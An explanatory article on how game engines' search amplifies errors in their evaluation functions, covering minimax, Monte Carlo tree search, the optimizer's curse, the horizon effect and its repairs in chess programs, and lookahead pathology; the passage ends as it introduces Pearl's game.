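# How search exploits errors in game engines' evaluation functions

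## How engines choose moves, and why the best-scored move is often overrated

A game engine is a computer program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess). Since the 1950s most engines have had two parts. A search generates positions that could arise from the current one, and an evaluation function estimates how good those positions are. The engine then plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. Some scores are too high and others too low, and a program that picks the best of thousands or millions of them tends to pick one that is too high. Engine programmers have met this problem in various forms since the first chess programs. It has since appeared in language models, where a learned score for the quality of an answer replaces the evaluation function.

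### Game trees and minimax

The possible continuations of a game form a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each new position branches again. A ply is one move by one player. Every line of play ends in a position where the rules assign an exact result of win, draw or loss. A computer that could follow every line to its end would need no estimates, because it could work backwards from these results to find each position's true value, which is the result of best play by both sides.

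Chess is far too large for this. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, puts the size of the chess tree at 10^47, which at a nanosecond per position would take 10^38 seconds. Programs therefore stop after some number of plies and apply the evaluation function, which estimates how good a position is without looking further ahead. Its classical form is a weighted sum:

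h = c1 × f1 + c2 × f2 + c3 × f3 + …

Each f measures one feature of the position, such as the balance of pieces, their freedom to move or the safety of the king, and each c is the weight of that feature. Chess programs usually count in pawns, with a rook worth about five and a queen about nine, so a score of +1.0 is an advantage of roughly one pawn. The strongest engines now evaluate positions with neural networks instead of hand-built sums. Plaat points out that programmers often tuned the hand-built functions for speed rather than accuracy, because a faster evaluation leaves time to examine more positions.

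Minimax uses the scores at the bottom of the tree to choose a move at the top, assuming that each side picks the move best for itself. In a two-ply tree adapted from one of Plaat's, the engine can play A or B, and the opponent then has two replies to each. Seen from the engine's side, the replies to A lead to positions worth 3 and 6, and the replies to B lead to positions worth 2 and 9. The 9 is the best position in the tree, but the opponent would never allow it. The opponent would choose the 3 after A and the 2 after B, so those are the values of the two moves, and the engine plays A.

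Suppose the evaluation function wrongly gives the third position 4 instead of 2. B then scores 4 and A still scores 3, so the engine plays B and reaches a position worth only 2. An equally large underestimate, 0 instead of 2, doesn't change the choice, because the engine plays A anyway. Underestimates can still do harm. If the evaluation function gives the first position 1 instead of 3, the engine passes over the better move, but the position it reaches was scored correctly. The engine therefore tends to choose positions it has overestimated and avoid those it has underestimated.

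Alpha-beta search gets the same answer as minimax with less work. In the tree above, once the engine knows that A is worth 3 and that one reply to B leads to a 2, B cannot be worth more than 2, so the engine can skip the position worth 9. With thirty moves in every position and a search of four plies, plain minimax scores 810,000 positions. By the formula Plaat gives, alpha-beta needs to score only 1,799 if it looks at the best moves first. Good programs come fairly close to that, since the first move they try is the best one in more than 90% of positions. This saving lets an engine search roughly twice as deep with the same effort. It does not reduce the effect of errors in the scores, because alpha-beta skips only positions that could not have changed the minimax choice.

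### Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax did poorly in Go, where nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function by hand. In 2006 Go programmers began to use a different method, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows its tree one position at a time and spends most of its effort on the moves that look promising. It repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. Selection. Starting from the root, the program follows a formula from move to move until it reaches a position with a move it has not yet tried.
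2. Expansion. It adds the position after that move to the tree.
3. Evaluation. In the original version the program plays random or nearly random moves from there to the end of the game, a so-called playout, and takes the exact result.
4. Backpropagation. It passes the result back up the path to the root. Each position on the path gains one visit, and its record of wins changes accordingly.

A playout gives the exact result of the game that the program just played, but hardly anyone would play that game. The result is only a noisy estimate of the position's value, so the program relies on many playouts.

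AlphaZero, the program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), replaced the playout with a neural network that takes the new position and gives two outputs. One is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the expected result, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. The other is a list of probabilities, one for each move. Many programs use two separate networks, a value network and a policy network, and these are the usual names even when one network produces both outputs, as in AlphaZero. The value network is an evaluation function in the full sense, so the search again relies on estimates, whereas playouts gave it the exact results of badly played games. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of MCTS with neural networks outside game playing, calls the third step "evaluation" because the word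 covers both playouts and value networks.

The selection formula decides where the effort goes. The best-known one is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". At each position the program follows the move with the highest value of

w/n + C × √(ln N / n)

where w is the number of wins recorded for the move so far, n the number of visits to the move, N the number of visits to the position it starts from, ln the natural logarithm, and C a constant that the programmer sets. Where it is the opponent's turn, w counts the opponent's wins. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second is a bonus for moves with few visits, and C sets its size.

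Plaat works through a small case with C = 1. Move a has one visit and one win, and move b has one visit and one loss. Their values are 1.83 and 0.83, so the next visit goes to a. If a keeps winning, then after ten visits in total, nine to a and one to b, its win rate is still perfect, but its value has dropped to 1.51 while that of b has risen to 1.52. The eleventh visit therefore goes to b, and in the same way the search eventually returns to every move.

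AlphaZero and its relatives use a variant, PUCT, in which the policy network has a say:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, P is the probability that the policy network assigns to the move, N and n are the visit counts as before, and c is again a constant. The bonus now scales with P and shrinks with 1/n instead of 1/√n, so it fades much faster. In a position with 100 visits, an unvisited move with P = 0.01 has a bonus of 0.10c, about the same as a move with P = 0.40 and 40 visits. A move with a low P can therefore go unvisited for a long time, which is a problem if it is the opponent's refutation.

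When time is up, MCTS normally plays the move with the most visits. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, gives the general rule, in which the program picks each move with probability proportional to its visit count raised to the power 1/τ, where τ is a "temperature". A low temperature selects the most-visited move nearly every time, and raising it adds variety. Plaat explains that visits are a safer guide than the average score because a move can have a high average from just three lucky visits.

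MCTS also differs from minimax in that it passes an average up the tree instead of a single score. In the four-position tree above, a plain average would score A at 4.5 and B at 5.5, and the engine would play the wrong move, because B's average includes a 9 that the opponent will not allow. MCTS avoids this error only because its selection formula sends more and more visits to the opponent's better replies, which moves the average toward the minimax value. For UCT, the average has been proven to converge to that value eventually.

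A move's average value can be slow to reflect a newly found reply. A contributor to *MCTS with minmax backup operator?*, a thread on a forum for chess programmers, observes that scores in chess stay fairly constant until the tree is large enough to contain some new tactic, and then jump. An average over many visits changes only gradually. Suppose a move has 10,000 visits with an average value of +0.30, and the search then finds a reply that makes it worth −0.90. It takes more than 3,300 further visits at −0.90 before the average falls to zero.

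Neural networks can badly misjudge particular positions. Silver and colleagues argue that MCTS averages out these errors over a large part of the tree, whereas alpha-beta search carries the largest ones up to the root. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it separately. AlphaZero beat the alpha-beta engine Stockfish, but the two programs differed in evaluation function and hardware as well as in how they combined scores. Silver and colleagues also note that earlier chess programs using MCTS without neural networks were much weaker than alpha-beta programs. How much averaging helps depends on how the errors are correlated.

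### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studied managers who rank projects by estimated value and choose the top one. It showed that the chosen project should be expected to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the top estimate introduces a bias. Auction theorists knew a version of this as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder for an oil field is likely to have overestimated the oil.

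Suppose a chess position has thirty legal moves, each with a true value of 0. The evaluation function scores the position after each move, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 pawns. No single score is biased, but the highest score is the largest of thirty errors. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a mathematical model of selection by panels, auctions and similar procedures, gives the general rule that the winner's average overestimate is the standard deviation of the error multiplied by the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. For thirty draws the expected maximum is 2.04, so the engine's top score is on average 2.04 × 0.5 = 1.02 pawns too high.

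A rough calculation supports this. If Φ(x) is the chance that one error lies below x standard deviations, the chance that all thirty do is Φ(x)^30, which equals one half when Φ(x) = 0.977, at x = 2.0. A passage from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, reprinted in the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, also puts the disappointment for thirty options at around twice the standard deviation. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of moves. The top score would be 0.77 pawns too high with ten moves and 1.25 pawns too high with a hundred.

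If the engine looks one ply further, it evaluates thirty replies to each of the thirty moves. All 900 resulting positions have a true value of 0, and each evaluation has its own error. Minimax scores each move by the reply that is worst for the engine, so the move's score is the lowest of thirty errors, on average 1.02 pawns too low. The engine then chooses the move with the highest score, which is about 0.43 pawns above the average of the thirty scores but still about 0.59 pawns too low.

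In the two-ply search, the chance that the highest of the thirty minima lies below x is [1 − (1 − Φ(x))^30]^30. This reaches one half at x = −1.18 standard deviations, or −0.59 pawns, and the mean is almost the same, at −1.17 standard deviations. With a third ply the score is again too high, by about 0.7 pawns, and with a fourth it is too low by about as much, because the error favors whichever side chooses last before the evaluation function is applied. The two-ply search still overrates the chosen move relative to its rivals, scoring it 0.43 pawns above the average of equally good moves.

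An engine can overrate a move and still choose well. If all thirty moves are equally good, any choice is fine, and only the score is wrong. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, separates two quantities that people often confuse: the winner's estimated value minus its own true value, and the winner's estimated value minus the true value of the best option. Subtracting the second from the first gives the value lost by picking the wrong option, which is zero when the winner is the best option.

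The curse is weaker when moves differ in quality, as real moves do. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice among three options with equally spaced true values and errors with a standard deviation of 1. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their first figures, which had understated the curse. When the three true values are equal, the chosen option is overrated by 0.85 on average. With a spacing of 1, this falls to 0.54, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. With a spacing of 3, it falls to 0.07, and the decision maker picks the best option 98% of the time. Arbuzov's formula for options of unequal quality extends this to thirty chess moves. If the moves' true values and the engine's errors both have a standard deviation of 0.5 pawns, the top score will be about 1.44 pawns above the average move. On average, the chosen move is really about 0.72 pawns better than the average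 move, and the engine overrates it by the same amount.

The damage is worse when some scores are more reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. In the commenter's draw, the highest label was 60, so anyone choosing by label would have taken 45 coins instead of 50. Arbuzov gives a more extreme example, in which ten bidders compete for the same item and one has a perfect estimate. That bidder wins only if the other nine all estimate too low, which happens about once in five hundred auctions.

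A move with an exact score can lose to moves whose scores are too high. Suppose a position has thirty moves, all truly worth a draw, and one of them ends the game at once. That move's score of 0 comes from the rules and has no error. An engine that picks the highest score will play it only if the other twenty-nine scores all happen to be too low, and the odds against that are about 500 million to one. This does no harm when the moves are equal, but if the others were slightly worse than a draw, the engine would still nearly always choose one of them. An exact result inside the search tree corrects the score of its own line but not the scores of competing lines. Only a forced win is sure to avoid this problem, because no estimate can beat its score.

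Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, with a larger adjustment for less reliable estimates. If all estimates are equally reliable and start from the same expectation, this changes the scores but not the ranking. Otherwise, it can also change the choice, as it would with the boxes. MCTS does something loosely similar. A move with an inflated score attracts more visits, and because each visit examines another continuation, the inflation may shrink before the engine chooses a move. Choosing the move with the most visits then penalizes a high average based on few visits.

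The arithmetic above assumes independent errors, but the errors of real evaluation functions are correlated. Two positions that differ by one move share most of their pieces and structure, so whatever the function gets wrong about one it probably gets wrong about the other. An error common to all thirty moves shifts every score equally and cannot change which move the engine chooses. Correlation therefore weakens the selection of random errors. If the errors of the thirty scores have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the part of the one-pawn overestimate that comes from selection falls to 0.72 pawns, and at 0.9 it falls to 0.32.

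But correlation also limits how much averaging helps. In Arbuzov's model, averaging k judges whose errors have correlation ρ is only as good as averaging k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. The formula was made for review panels and hiring committees, but it applies equally well to positions in a search tree. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training. If the errors of 800 evaluations had a correlation of only 0.1, their average would be about as good as that of ten independent evaluations. MCTS therefore cancels only the independent part of the error, which may not be the larger part.

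### The evaluation function as a proxy

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation about monetary policy in the 1970s.

An evaluation function is a proxy in this sense. The engine maximizes an estimate because it usually can't calculate the exact result, which is what counts in a game. The estimate follows the result well over ordinary positions, since programmers would otherwise have replaced it. But a search picks out positions with extreme scores, and a high score is partly a sign of a good position and partly of an error. The mild form of this problem is the optimizer's curse, which arises even when the proxy is right on average. A proxy that is consistently wrong in one direction can do more damage. A search can arrive at a score that is wrong in its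 favour in three ways, and what helps against one may do little against the others.

**Search stops too early.** Suppose the last ply of a line is a queen capturing a pawn. The evaluation function counts one extra pawn. If the opponent can recapture on the next ply, the engine has lost a queen for a pawn, and the score is wrong by nine pawns. Chess programmers call such errors the horizon effect. The engine can correct the score by searching further along that one line.

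**Search selects random errors.** When an engine compares thirty equally good moves, it picks the one whose score is raised most by random error. The more scores it compares, the larger that error is likely to be. More evaluations of the same line help, as does averaging scores or marking down unreliable ones.

**Search steers toward systematic errors.** Some evaluation errors affect a whole class of positions. The standard example in chess is the fortress, where the side with less material has a defence the other side cannot break. An evaluation function that counts pieces will favour the attacker in every such position, however long the game goes on.

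The thirty moves show why the last of these is so hard to remove. Suppose that one of them leads to a fortress, and that the evaluation function overrates every position after that move by 1.5 pawns, on top of the usual random errors. An engine that looks one ply ahead picks this move about 81% of the time. Otherwise, some other move has a random error large enough to beat it. An engine that looks two plies ahead picks the fortress more than 99.9% of the time. Minimax gives each move the lowest score among its thirty replies, which removes the large positive random errors that sometimes let another move win. But no reply leads out of the fortress, so the 1.5-pawn error remains. Averaging over thousands of positions would not remove it either.

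Deeper search helps only if it reaches something that contradicts the evaluation function. In a fortress, that could be a draw under the fifty-move rule, which requires fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move, so the draw may be a hundred plies away.

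## The horizon effect in chess programs and its repairs, 1950 to 1997

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), written before any computer had played a full game of chess, Claude Shannon described the danger of stopping a search too early. He proposed scoring positions with a weighted sum that counts a queen as nine pawns, a rook as five, and a bishop or knight as three, with small corrections for weak pawns and the number of legal moves. Such a formula makes sense only in "relatively quiescent positions". If the search stops halfway through an exchange of queens, the formula puts one side nine pawns ahead, even though the other side can recapture on the next ply.

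Shannon's remedy was a second function that tests whether a position has settled. It returns 1 if any piece is attacked by a piece of lower value, if any piece has more attackers than defenders, or if certain checks are possible, and 0 otherwise. The program would follow each line for at least two moves and then continue until the function returned 0, up to a limit of about ten moves. Shannon called this a type B strategy, and it also skipped moves that looked pointless. A type A program examines every line to the same depth, even if that means stopping while a king is in check. Shannon expected type A programs to be weak and slow. Three moves by each side lead to about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes to evaluate at a microsecond each.

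By the early 1970s, the typical chess program examined many moves in every position to a depth of about five plies, then followed only captures.

### Berliner's bishop

Hans Berliner, a world correspondence chess champion turned computer scientist, found that this compromise produced errors of its own. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973), he called them the horizon effect and traced them to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rule for stopping the search. The team behind the program Mr. Turk was already calling it the "ostrich effect" in 1971, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect*.

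Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives the fullest early account of the horizon effect. The evaluation function scores only the last position of a line, and anything it can't detect there "does not exist as far as the program is concerned". The search tries moves in every possible order, and some orders delay a loss until after the last ply of the main search. Beyond that ply the program considers only captures, so if the loss requires a quiet move, the program never examines that move and scores the line too high.

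Berliner's main example has a white bishop on a4. (The letters a to h and the numbers 1 to 8 name the squares. K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, x marks a capture, a move without a capital letter is a pawn move, and three dots precede a move by Black.) A black pawn on b5 attacks the bishop. It can retreat to b3, but then the pawn move ...c4 traps it there, so White is going to lose it. The program searches three plies and then looks at captures. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, retells the example in modern notation:

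1. The program tries 1.Bb3. Black replies 1...c4, White makes some third move, and the capture search finds that the pawn takes the bishop. The program scores the line as a lost bishop and keeps looking.
2. It tries 1.e5, which attacks a black knight on f6. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, so Black's best reply is 1...dxe5. White then plays 2.Bb3, and the three plies are over. No capture wins the bishop, and ...c4 is not a capture. The score is one pawn down with the bishop safe, so the program plays 1.e5.
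3. Black takes the pawn, and the program searches again from the new position. The horizon has moved two plies, so ...c4 is back in view. The program now finds 2.Rxd7 Nxd7 3.Bb3, which gives up a rook for a bishop and again seems to save the bishop on a4.

By Shannon's values, White has then lost material worth one pawn on the first delay and two on the second. Together these losses equal the value of a bishop, and Black still wins the bishop. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

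White was going to lose the bishop in every line. Most of the scores included that loss and were roughly right, but the search picked a line whose score left it out. As in the two-ply example in the previous section, the search preferred an overrated position. Here, though, the error comes from the order of moves rather than from chance, and a search that tries all orders will find one that produces it.

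*Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991), an encyclopedia article, gives an example with a larger loss, based on a study by Hermann Kaindl. A white bishop on a1 attacks the black queen on g7 along the long diagonal, and the queen can't leave the diagonal because the black king is behind it on h8. The best Black can do is trade the queen for the bishop, a net loss of six pawns by Shannon's values. But Black also has four pawns that can move onto the diagonal one at a time, and the bishop takes each of them. Those four sacrifices and four captures fill eight plies, so an eight-ply search may score the line as saving the queen for four pawns. Black then loses the queen anyway, and the total loss rises from six pawns to ten.

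The same arithmetic limits how long a program can keep sacrificing, because it gives up material to hide a loss only while the total sacrificed is smaller than that loss. If every delay sacrifices at least a pawn, the program will use at most five delays to hide a six-pawn loss, which take ten plies including the opponent's replies. A search much deeper than that will still find the loss. This limit does not apply to delays that sacrifice nothing, such as a check that the opponent answers with a king move.

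Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT in the 1960s, contained an early repair. Whenever the search found a new best line, the program extended it by two plies to check whether the reason for preferring it still held. This is enough in the bishop example, because the two extra plies include ...c4. Berliner objected that the repair works only against threats that take one move to carry out. The programs of the day played too weakly for anyone to notice this limitation.

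### Gains taken too soon

The bishop example illustrates what Berliner called the negative horizon effect, in which a program postpones a loss. In the positive form, a program grabs a gain too early or when the gain won't last. Berliner thought earlier writers had largely overlooked this positive form.

In one example, White has a pawn about to promote. A three-ply search finds that White can push the pawn to d7, and Black has to give up a knight for it to stop White getting a new queen. White comes out ahead in material but must then force checkmate with a bishop and a knight, which is notoriously hard. Two quiet bishop moves would have forced the pawn through without letting Black give up the knight for it. The program doesn't play them because the larger gain lies beyond the three plies it searches. In another example, White can open a file for a rook at any time, and Black can't prevent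 it. White should first put the rook on the file. The program opens the file immediately because the position at the last ply, with the file open and the rook on it, scores well. One ply beyond the search, Black puts a rook on the same file.

These two cases need a different cure from the bishop example. In the pawn example, the gain is real and the program scores it about right, but it scores the quiet alternative too low. Searching further along the chosen line won't reveal that error. Berliner argued that the program instead needed the knowledge to recognize that the pawn can't be stopped and to treat it as a secure gain.

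In a third example, White would like a knight on e5, but Black can drive it away with a pawn. A five-ply search exchanges pawns and rooks first, so that the knight reaches e5 at exactly the fifth ply and the search stops before Black's pawn move. White therefore commits itself to a pawn exchange for the sake of a knight move that doesn't work. Berliner classifies this as the positive form, though the mechanism is the same one that hid the loss of the bishop.

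### Quiescence search

The standard repair for unfinished exchanges is quiescence search, which follows captures beyond the last ply of the main search until the position is quiet. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. Apply the evaluation function to the current position. This is the "stand pat" score, which the side to move can have by declining to capture anything.
2. Try each capture, and score the resulting position by the same procedure from the opponent's side.
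3. Return whichever is better for the side to move, the stand-pat score or the best capture.

The stand-pat score is necessary because players don't have to capture. Suppose White is one pawn ahead at the last ply, and its only possible capture is taking a protected pawn with the queen. The capture would raise White's score to +2, and the recapture would lower it to −7. Without the option of standing pat, the search would return −7 instead of +1, even though White can make another move.

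Quiescence search handles Shannon's exchange of queens and most other sequences of captures. It fails on the bishop because the pawn move ...c4 captures nothing. Shannon's test would also have failed, because nothing attacks the bishop on b3 until the pawn reaches c4.

The stand-pat score can also be wrong by itself, because it assumes that the side to move has a quiet move at least as good as the current evaluation. When a black pawn attacks both a white rook and a white knight, White can save only one of them, but the stand-pat score counts both. Marsland names such forks and mate threats as what quiescence searches handled worst.

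Programmers could add more kinds of move to quiescence search, such as checks and advances by pawns close to promotion, but this search runs at the end of every line, so each added kind multiplies the positions it has to visit. Marsland describes versions that ranged from searching the captures on a single square to searching all captures and all replies to check. Kaindl had found that versions with more chess knowledge were less prone to the horizon effect, yet in 1991 Marsland still called the effect an unresolved defect in all programs.

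Mac Hack had a mechanism of this kind called "crossovers". A former colleague of Greenblatt's recalls on the Chessprogramming wiki that it looked further ahead only where pieces were still under attack, which led to awkward comparisons between evaluations from different depths. This is a problem because the errors that minimax selects favour whichever side moves last, so a line that stops one ply later can carry the opposite bias.

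Berliner wanted to abolish the boundary by using the same rules for choosing moves throughout the search. His thesis program, CAPS-II, did this. It considered few moves in each position, generally searched ten plies deep, and recorded the causes of the losses it found so that it could look specifically for remedies. It solved some deep tactical problems that other programs could not, but by Berliner's account it did not play very good chess.

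### Extending forcing lines

Most programmers took a simpler route and let the main search go deeper where one side had little choice. In a check extension, the program adds one ply to the remaining depth whenever a move gives check, so a check and its reply together reduce the depth by one ply instead of two. The extra computation is modest because a side in check has few legal replies, and the extension makes it harder for a series of checks to delay a loss beyond the search depth.

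A combination from Berliner's thesis shows how much extending the search for checks can reduce the nominal depth a program needs. White sacrifices the queen and forces mate on the tenth move, so the line is 19 plies long. Berliner used it to argue that programs limited to five plies could never find such moves. But White's first eight moves are all checks, so a program that added one ply for each would need a nominal depth of only 11. The line would be easier still to find if the ninth move weren't a quiet pawn move, which gets no extension. In the examples above, ...c4 and the pawn moves in front of Kaindl's queen also get no extension, because they don't give check.

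Singular extensions, which Thomas Anantharaman, Murray Campbell and Feng-hsiung Hsu introduced in 1988, go further. Marsland calls them a first step toward a better way of choosing which lines to extend. The program checks whether any other move scores within a set margin of the one that looks best, and if none does, it searches the best move one ply deeper. This is well suited to countering the horizon effect, because a delaying sacrifice usually has one good answer, which is to take the material. After 2.Rxd7 in the bishop example, Black should recapture on d7, and no other move is likely to come close. If the program treats every such capture as singular, Kaindl's four pawn sacrifices use up about four plies of search depth instead of eight.

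The program has to search further to show that the alternatives are worse. A position with two adequate replies gets no extension, even if the play is otherwise forced. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Robert Hyatt, main author of the program Cray Blitz, wrote in 2006 that extensions can reduce the horizon effect but never eliminate it.

### Null moves and zugzwang

All these repairs take extra time on some lines, which leaves less for others. Null-move pruning, which programmers were testing around 1990, saves a great deal of time. It works because having the move is nearly always an advantage in chess. The program lets the side to move pass, which the rules forbid, and searches the resulting position two or three plies less deeply than usual. If the side that passed is still doing so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the program skips the full search. With 35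 legal moves in a typical position, efficient alpha-beta search takes about six times longer for each additional ply, so a search that is two plies shallower takes about a thirty-fifth of the time.

In some positions, though, every legal move makes things worse, which chess players call zugzwang, German for the compulsion to move. For example, White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e4, and Black has only a king on e7. With best play, the game is a draw if White is to move, but Black loses if Black is to move, because the black king has to step aside and let the white king through. A program testing Black's position with a null move lets Black pass and searches the drawn position. It may then score the original position as at least a draw for Black and never examine the moves that would have shown the loss.

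The search would return the wrong result here even if the evaluation function gave exact scores at the bottom of the tree, because it scored a line that the rules don't allow. The stand-pat score fails in zugzwang for the same reason, since it also lets a side decline to move. Most programs therefore turn null moves off when the side to move is in check or has only its king and pawns left. Some confirm the result with a shallower search in which the side must move. Zugzwang is rare while many pieces are on the board, so the deeper search that null moves make possible is usually worth the occasional error.

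The reduced depth adds a second source of error. The null-move search has a nearer horizon than the search it replaces, so it can miss a slow threat that the deeper search would find. The program then skips a position in which the side to move is already in trouble.

### Endgame tablebases

Endings are also where a program can do without estimates. Shannon considered a "dictionary" that listed the correct move for every chess position, and dismissed it because there are about 10^43 positions. For positions with only a few pieces, however, such a dictionary is feasible. It is called an endgame tablebase, and a computer builds it by working backwards from the end of the game:

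1. List every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move, and mark the checkmates as lost for the side to move.
2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing changes. All remaining positions are draws.

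Captures and promotions lead to other sets of pieces, so the computer has to solve those sets first. With five pieces there are at most 64^5 × 2, or about 2.1 billion, positions, and a sixth piece multiplies this maximum by 64.

When a search reaches a position in the tablebase, it looks up the exact result instead of calling the evaluation function, so there is no horizon beyond that point. The search needs only to reach the last capture before a result that might be dozens of plies away. Heinz reports that the program DarkThought, playing without tablebases in 1995, played into endings that it scored as draws in two blitz games. White had a forced mate with a knight in both, in two moves in one ending and in three in the other. DarkThought detected the loss only once it had reached the ending.

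Tablebases correct the evaluation only in lines that reach them. The search still rejects a tablebase draw if it wrongly scores another line as slightly better than a draw, as with the drawing move among thirty in the previous section. Many early tablebases also did not account for the fifty-move rule, so some of their wins were draws under tournament rules.

### Berliner's prediction

Berliner claimed that the structure of the best programs of 1973 "cannot be extended to play Master level chess". He had reasonable evidence. Greenblatt's program had reached Class C, just below the median of American tournament players, and no program since had kept a higher rating. Berliner judged that a master must look 14 or more plies ahead at least once in every game, while programs could search only about five.

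The main programs that followed had the results below. Depths after 1973 are approximate middlegame figures and exclude extensions.

| Program | Year | Depth in plies | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical strong programs | 1968–1973 | 5 | Class C (1400–1599) |
| Belle | 1983 | 8–9 | US master (2200) |
| Hitech | late 1980s | 8–9 | Senior master (2400) |
| Deep Thought | 1989 | 10 | 2500 |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 12 | Beat the world champion |

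On this rating scale, a player rated 2200 should score about 98% against one rated 1500.

Belle refuted the prediction within ten years. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Labs had built it around special-purpose hardware, and it used the method Berliner had dismissed, searching every move to a fixed depth and then resolving the captures. Marsland reports that it won a $5,000 prize for reaching a US master rating. It had already beaten Chaos in a 1980 playoff for the world computer championship. Chaos was one of the few remaining programs that examined only selected moves, and Marsland took the result as perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge. One playoff isn't much evidence, but later ratings support the same conclusion.

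Berliner also moved away from the narrow, carefully reasoned search of CAPS-II. His program Hitech relied on fast chips to generate moves. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, dates it to 1985 at Carnegie Mellon University, where he developed it with Carl Ebeling and Murray Campbell. According to the biographical article *Hans Berliner*, it was the first program to reach a rating of 2400.

Hsu recalls in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) that an original goal was to find out what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. Deep Thought was the first attempt. Its successor, Deep Blue, had 480 custom chess chips. Schaeffer notes in *A Gamut of Games* (2001) that it examined 200 million positions a second, against about two for the human player. At that speed, it would have searched Shannon's billion positions in five seconds. In May 1997 it beat the world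 champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½.

These figures also show why the prediction had seemed safe. With 35 legal moves per position and well-ordered alpha-beta search, going from 5 plies to 12 takes about 250,000 times as much work. Berliner assumed, in effect, that nobody would ever have that much computing power for a chess move. The premise that a master has to see 14 plies ahead may well have been right. Deep Blue could look that far ahead, searching about 12 plies everywhere and more in forcing lines.

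Deep Blue's victory doesn't isolate the effect of search depth. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) list its chips, parallel search, strong emphasis on search extensions and complex evaluation function among the reasons for its success. Amir Ban, who co-wrote the chess program Junior, argued in 1998 that exposure to horizon effects limits a program's strength more than its depth does, and that simply searching deeper is a poor way to reduce that exposure. If he is right, the extensions may have contributed more than the table suggests. Theorists took up the separate question of whether extra depth can make decisions worse in 1979.

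In 1983 Friedel drew a lost position against a popular chess computer by declining to take its trapped knight. The computer gave up the pawns it needed to win, one after another, to delay the knight's capture. ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* calls such tricks "almost impossible" against current programs.

### Fortresses and slow plans

Berliner's thesis also contains a position in which captures and threats play no part. White is a pawn ahead in a king-and-pawn ending. A five-ply program moves its king to e3 because the evaluation function rewards a king in the centre. On the next move the king is already on its best square, so the program has to move it to a slightly worse one. The winning plan is to walk the king around through a3 and attack the black pawns from the side. Each step takes two plies, and the score gets worse for most of the walk because the king is leaving the centre.

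A deep enough search will find this plan, since the walk ends with the capture of a pawn. But Berliner adds a white pawn on b4 and a black pawn on b5, which makes the position a draw. This is a fortress like those in the previous section. White is still a pawn ahead, and searching deeper doesn't correct the score until the search reaches the fifty-move rule. Quiescence search doesn't help because the position is already quiet, and extensions don't help because nothing is forced. A tablebase would give the right answer, but only for positions with few enough pieces.

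The problem persisted for decades after Deep Blue. In 2020 a reader of Friedel posted a position in which White draws by offering a bishop that Black can't take without giving stalemate. Engines decline the bishop and keep a large material advantage, but by the reader's account most never detect that the advantage cannot win. Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine, has since gained ways to correct such scores during the search.

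Human players exploited these weaknesses. Anti-computer play, which was most common in the 1990s and early 2000s, meant avoiding tactics, keeping the pawns locked and many pieces on the board, and building up an attack whose effects lay beyond the engine's horizon. A crowded board also reduces the engine's search depth, since more legal moves mean fewer plies in the same time. The results were mixed. Kasparov tried it against Deep Blue in 1997, using unusual openings to take the machine out of its stored moves, and later complained that playing anti-computer chess had also meant playing "anti-Kasparov chess". Vladimir Kramnik drew an eight-game match with the engine Deep Fritz in 2002.

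In a 2008 blitz game against the engine Rybka, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura locked the position and moved pieces back and forth behind the pawns. Rybka had more material and scored itself as ahead. When the fifty-move rule was about to end the game as a draw, Rybka opened the position and lost. It avoided the draw because it had wrongly estimated that playing on would score higher than the draw's exact score of 0.

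## When deeper search makes worse decisions, 1979 to 2024

While Belle's results were showing how much chess programs gain from extra plies, theorists found games in which searching deeper leads to worse choices. Dana Nau proved in a 1979 doctoral thesis that in an infinite class of game trees, a deeper search makes the choice of move more and more random, unless it reaches the end of the game. Donald Beal published a similar result in 1980, and Judea Pearl analysed its causes in 1983. The effect became known as lookahead pathology. Unlike a horizon effect, which deeper search eventually corrects, it gets worse with depth until the search reaches the exact results at the end of the game.

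### Pearl's game

The standard example is a game that Pearl invented to measure the efficiency of search methods. Each square of the board contains a random 1 or 0. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and discards one half. The second player cuts what remains horizontally and does the same. They alternate until one square is left. If it contains a 1, the player who made the last move wins, and otherwise the opponent does. Every position offers two moves, every game on a given board has the same length, and each square's value is independent of its neighbors' values.

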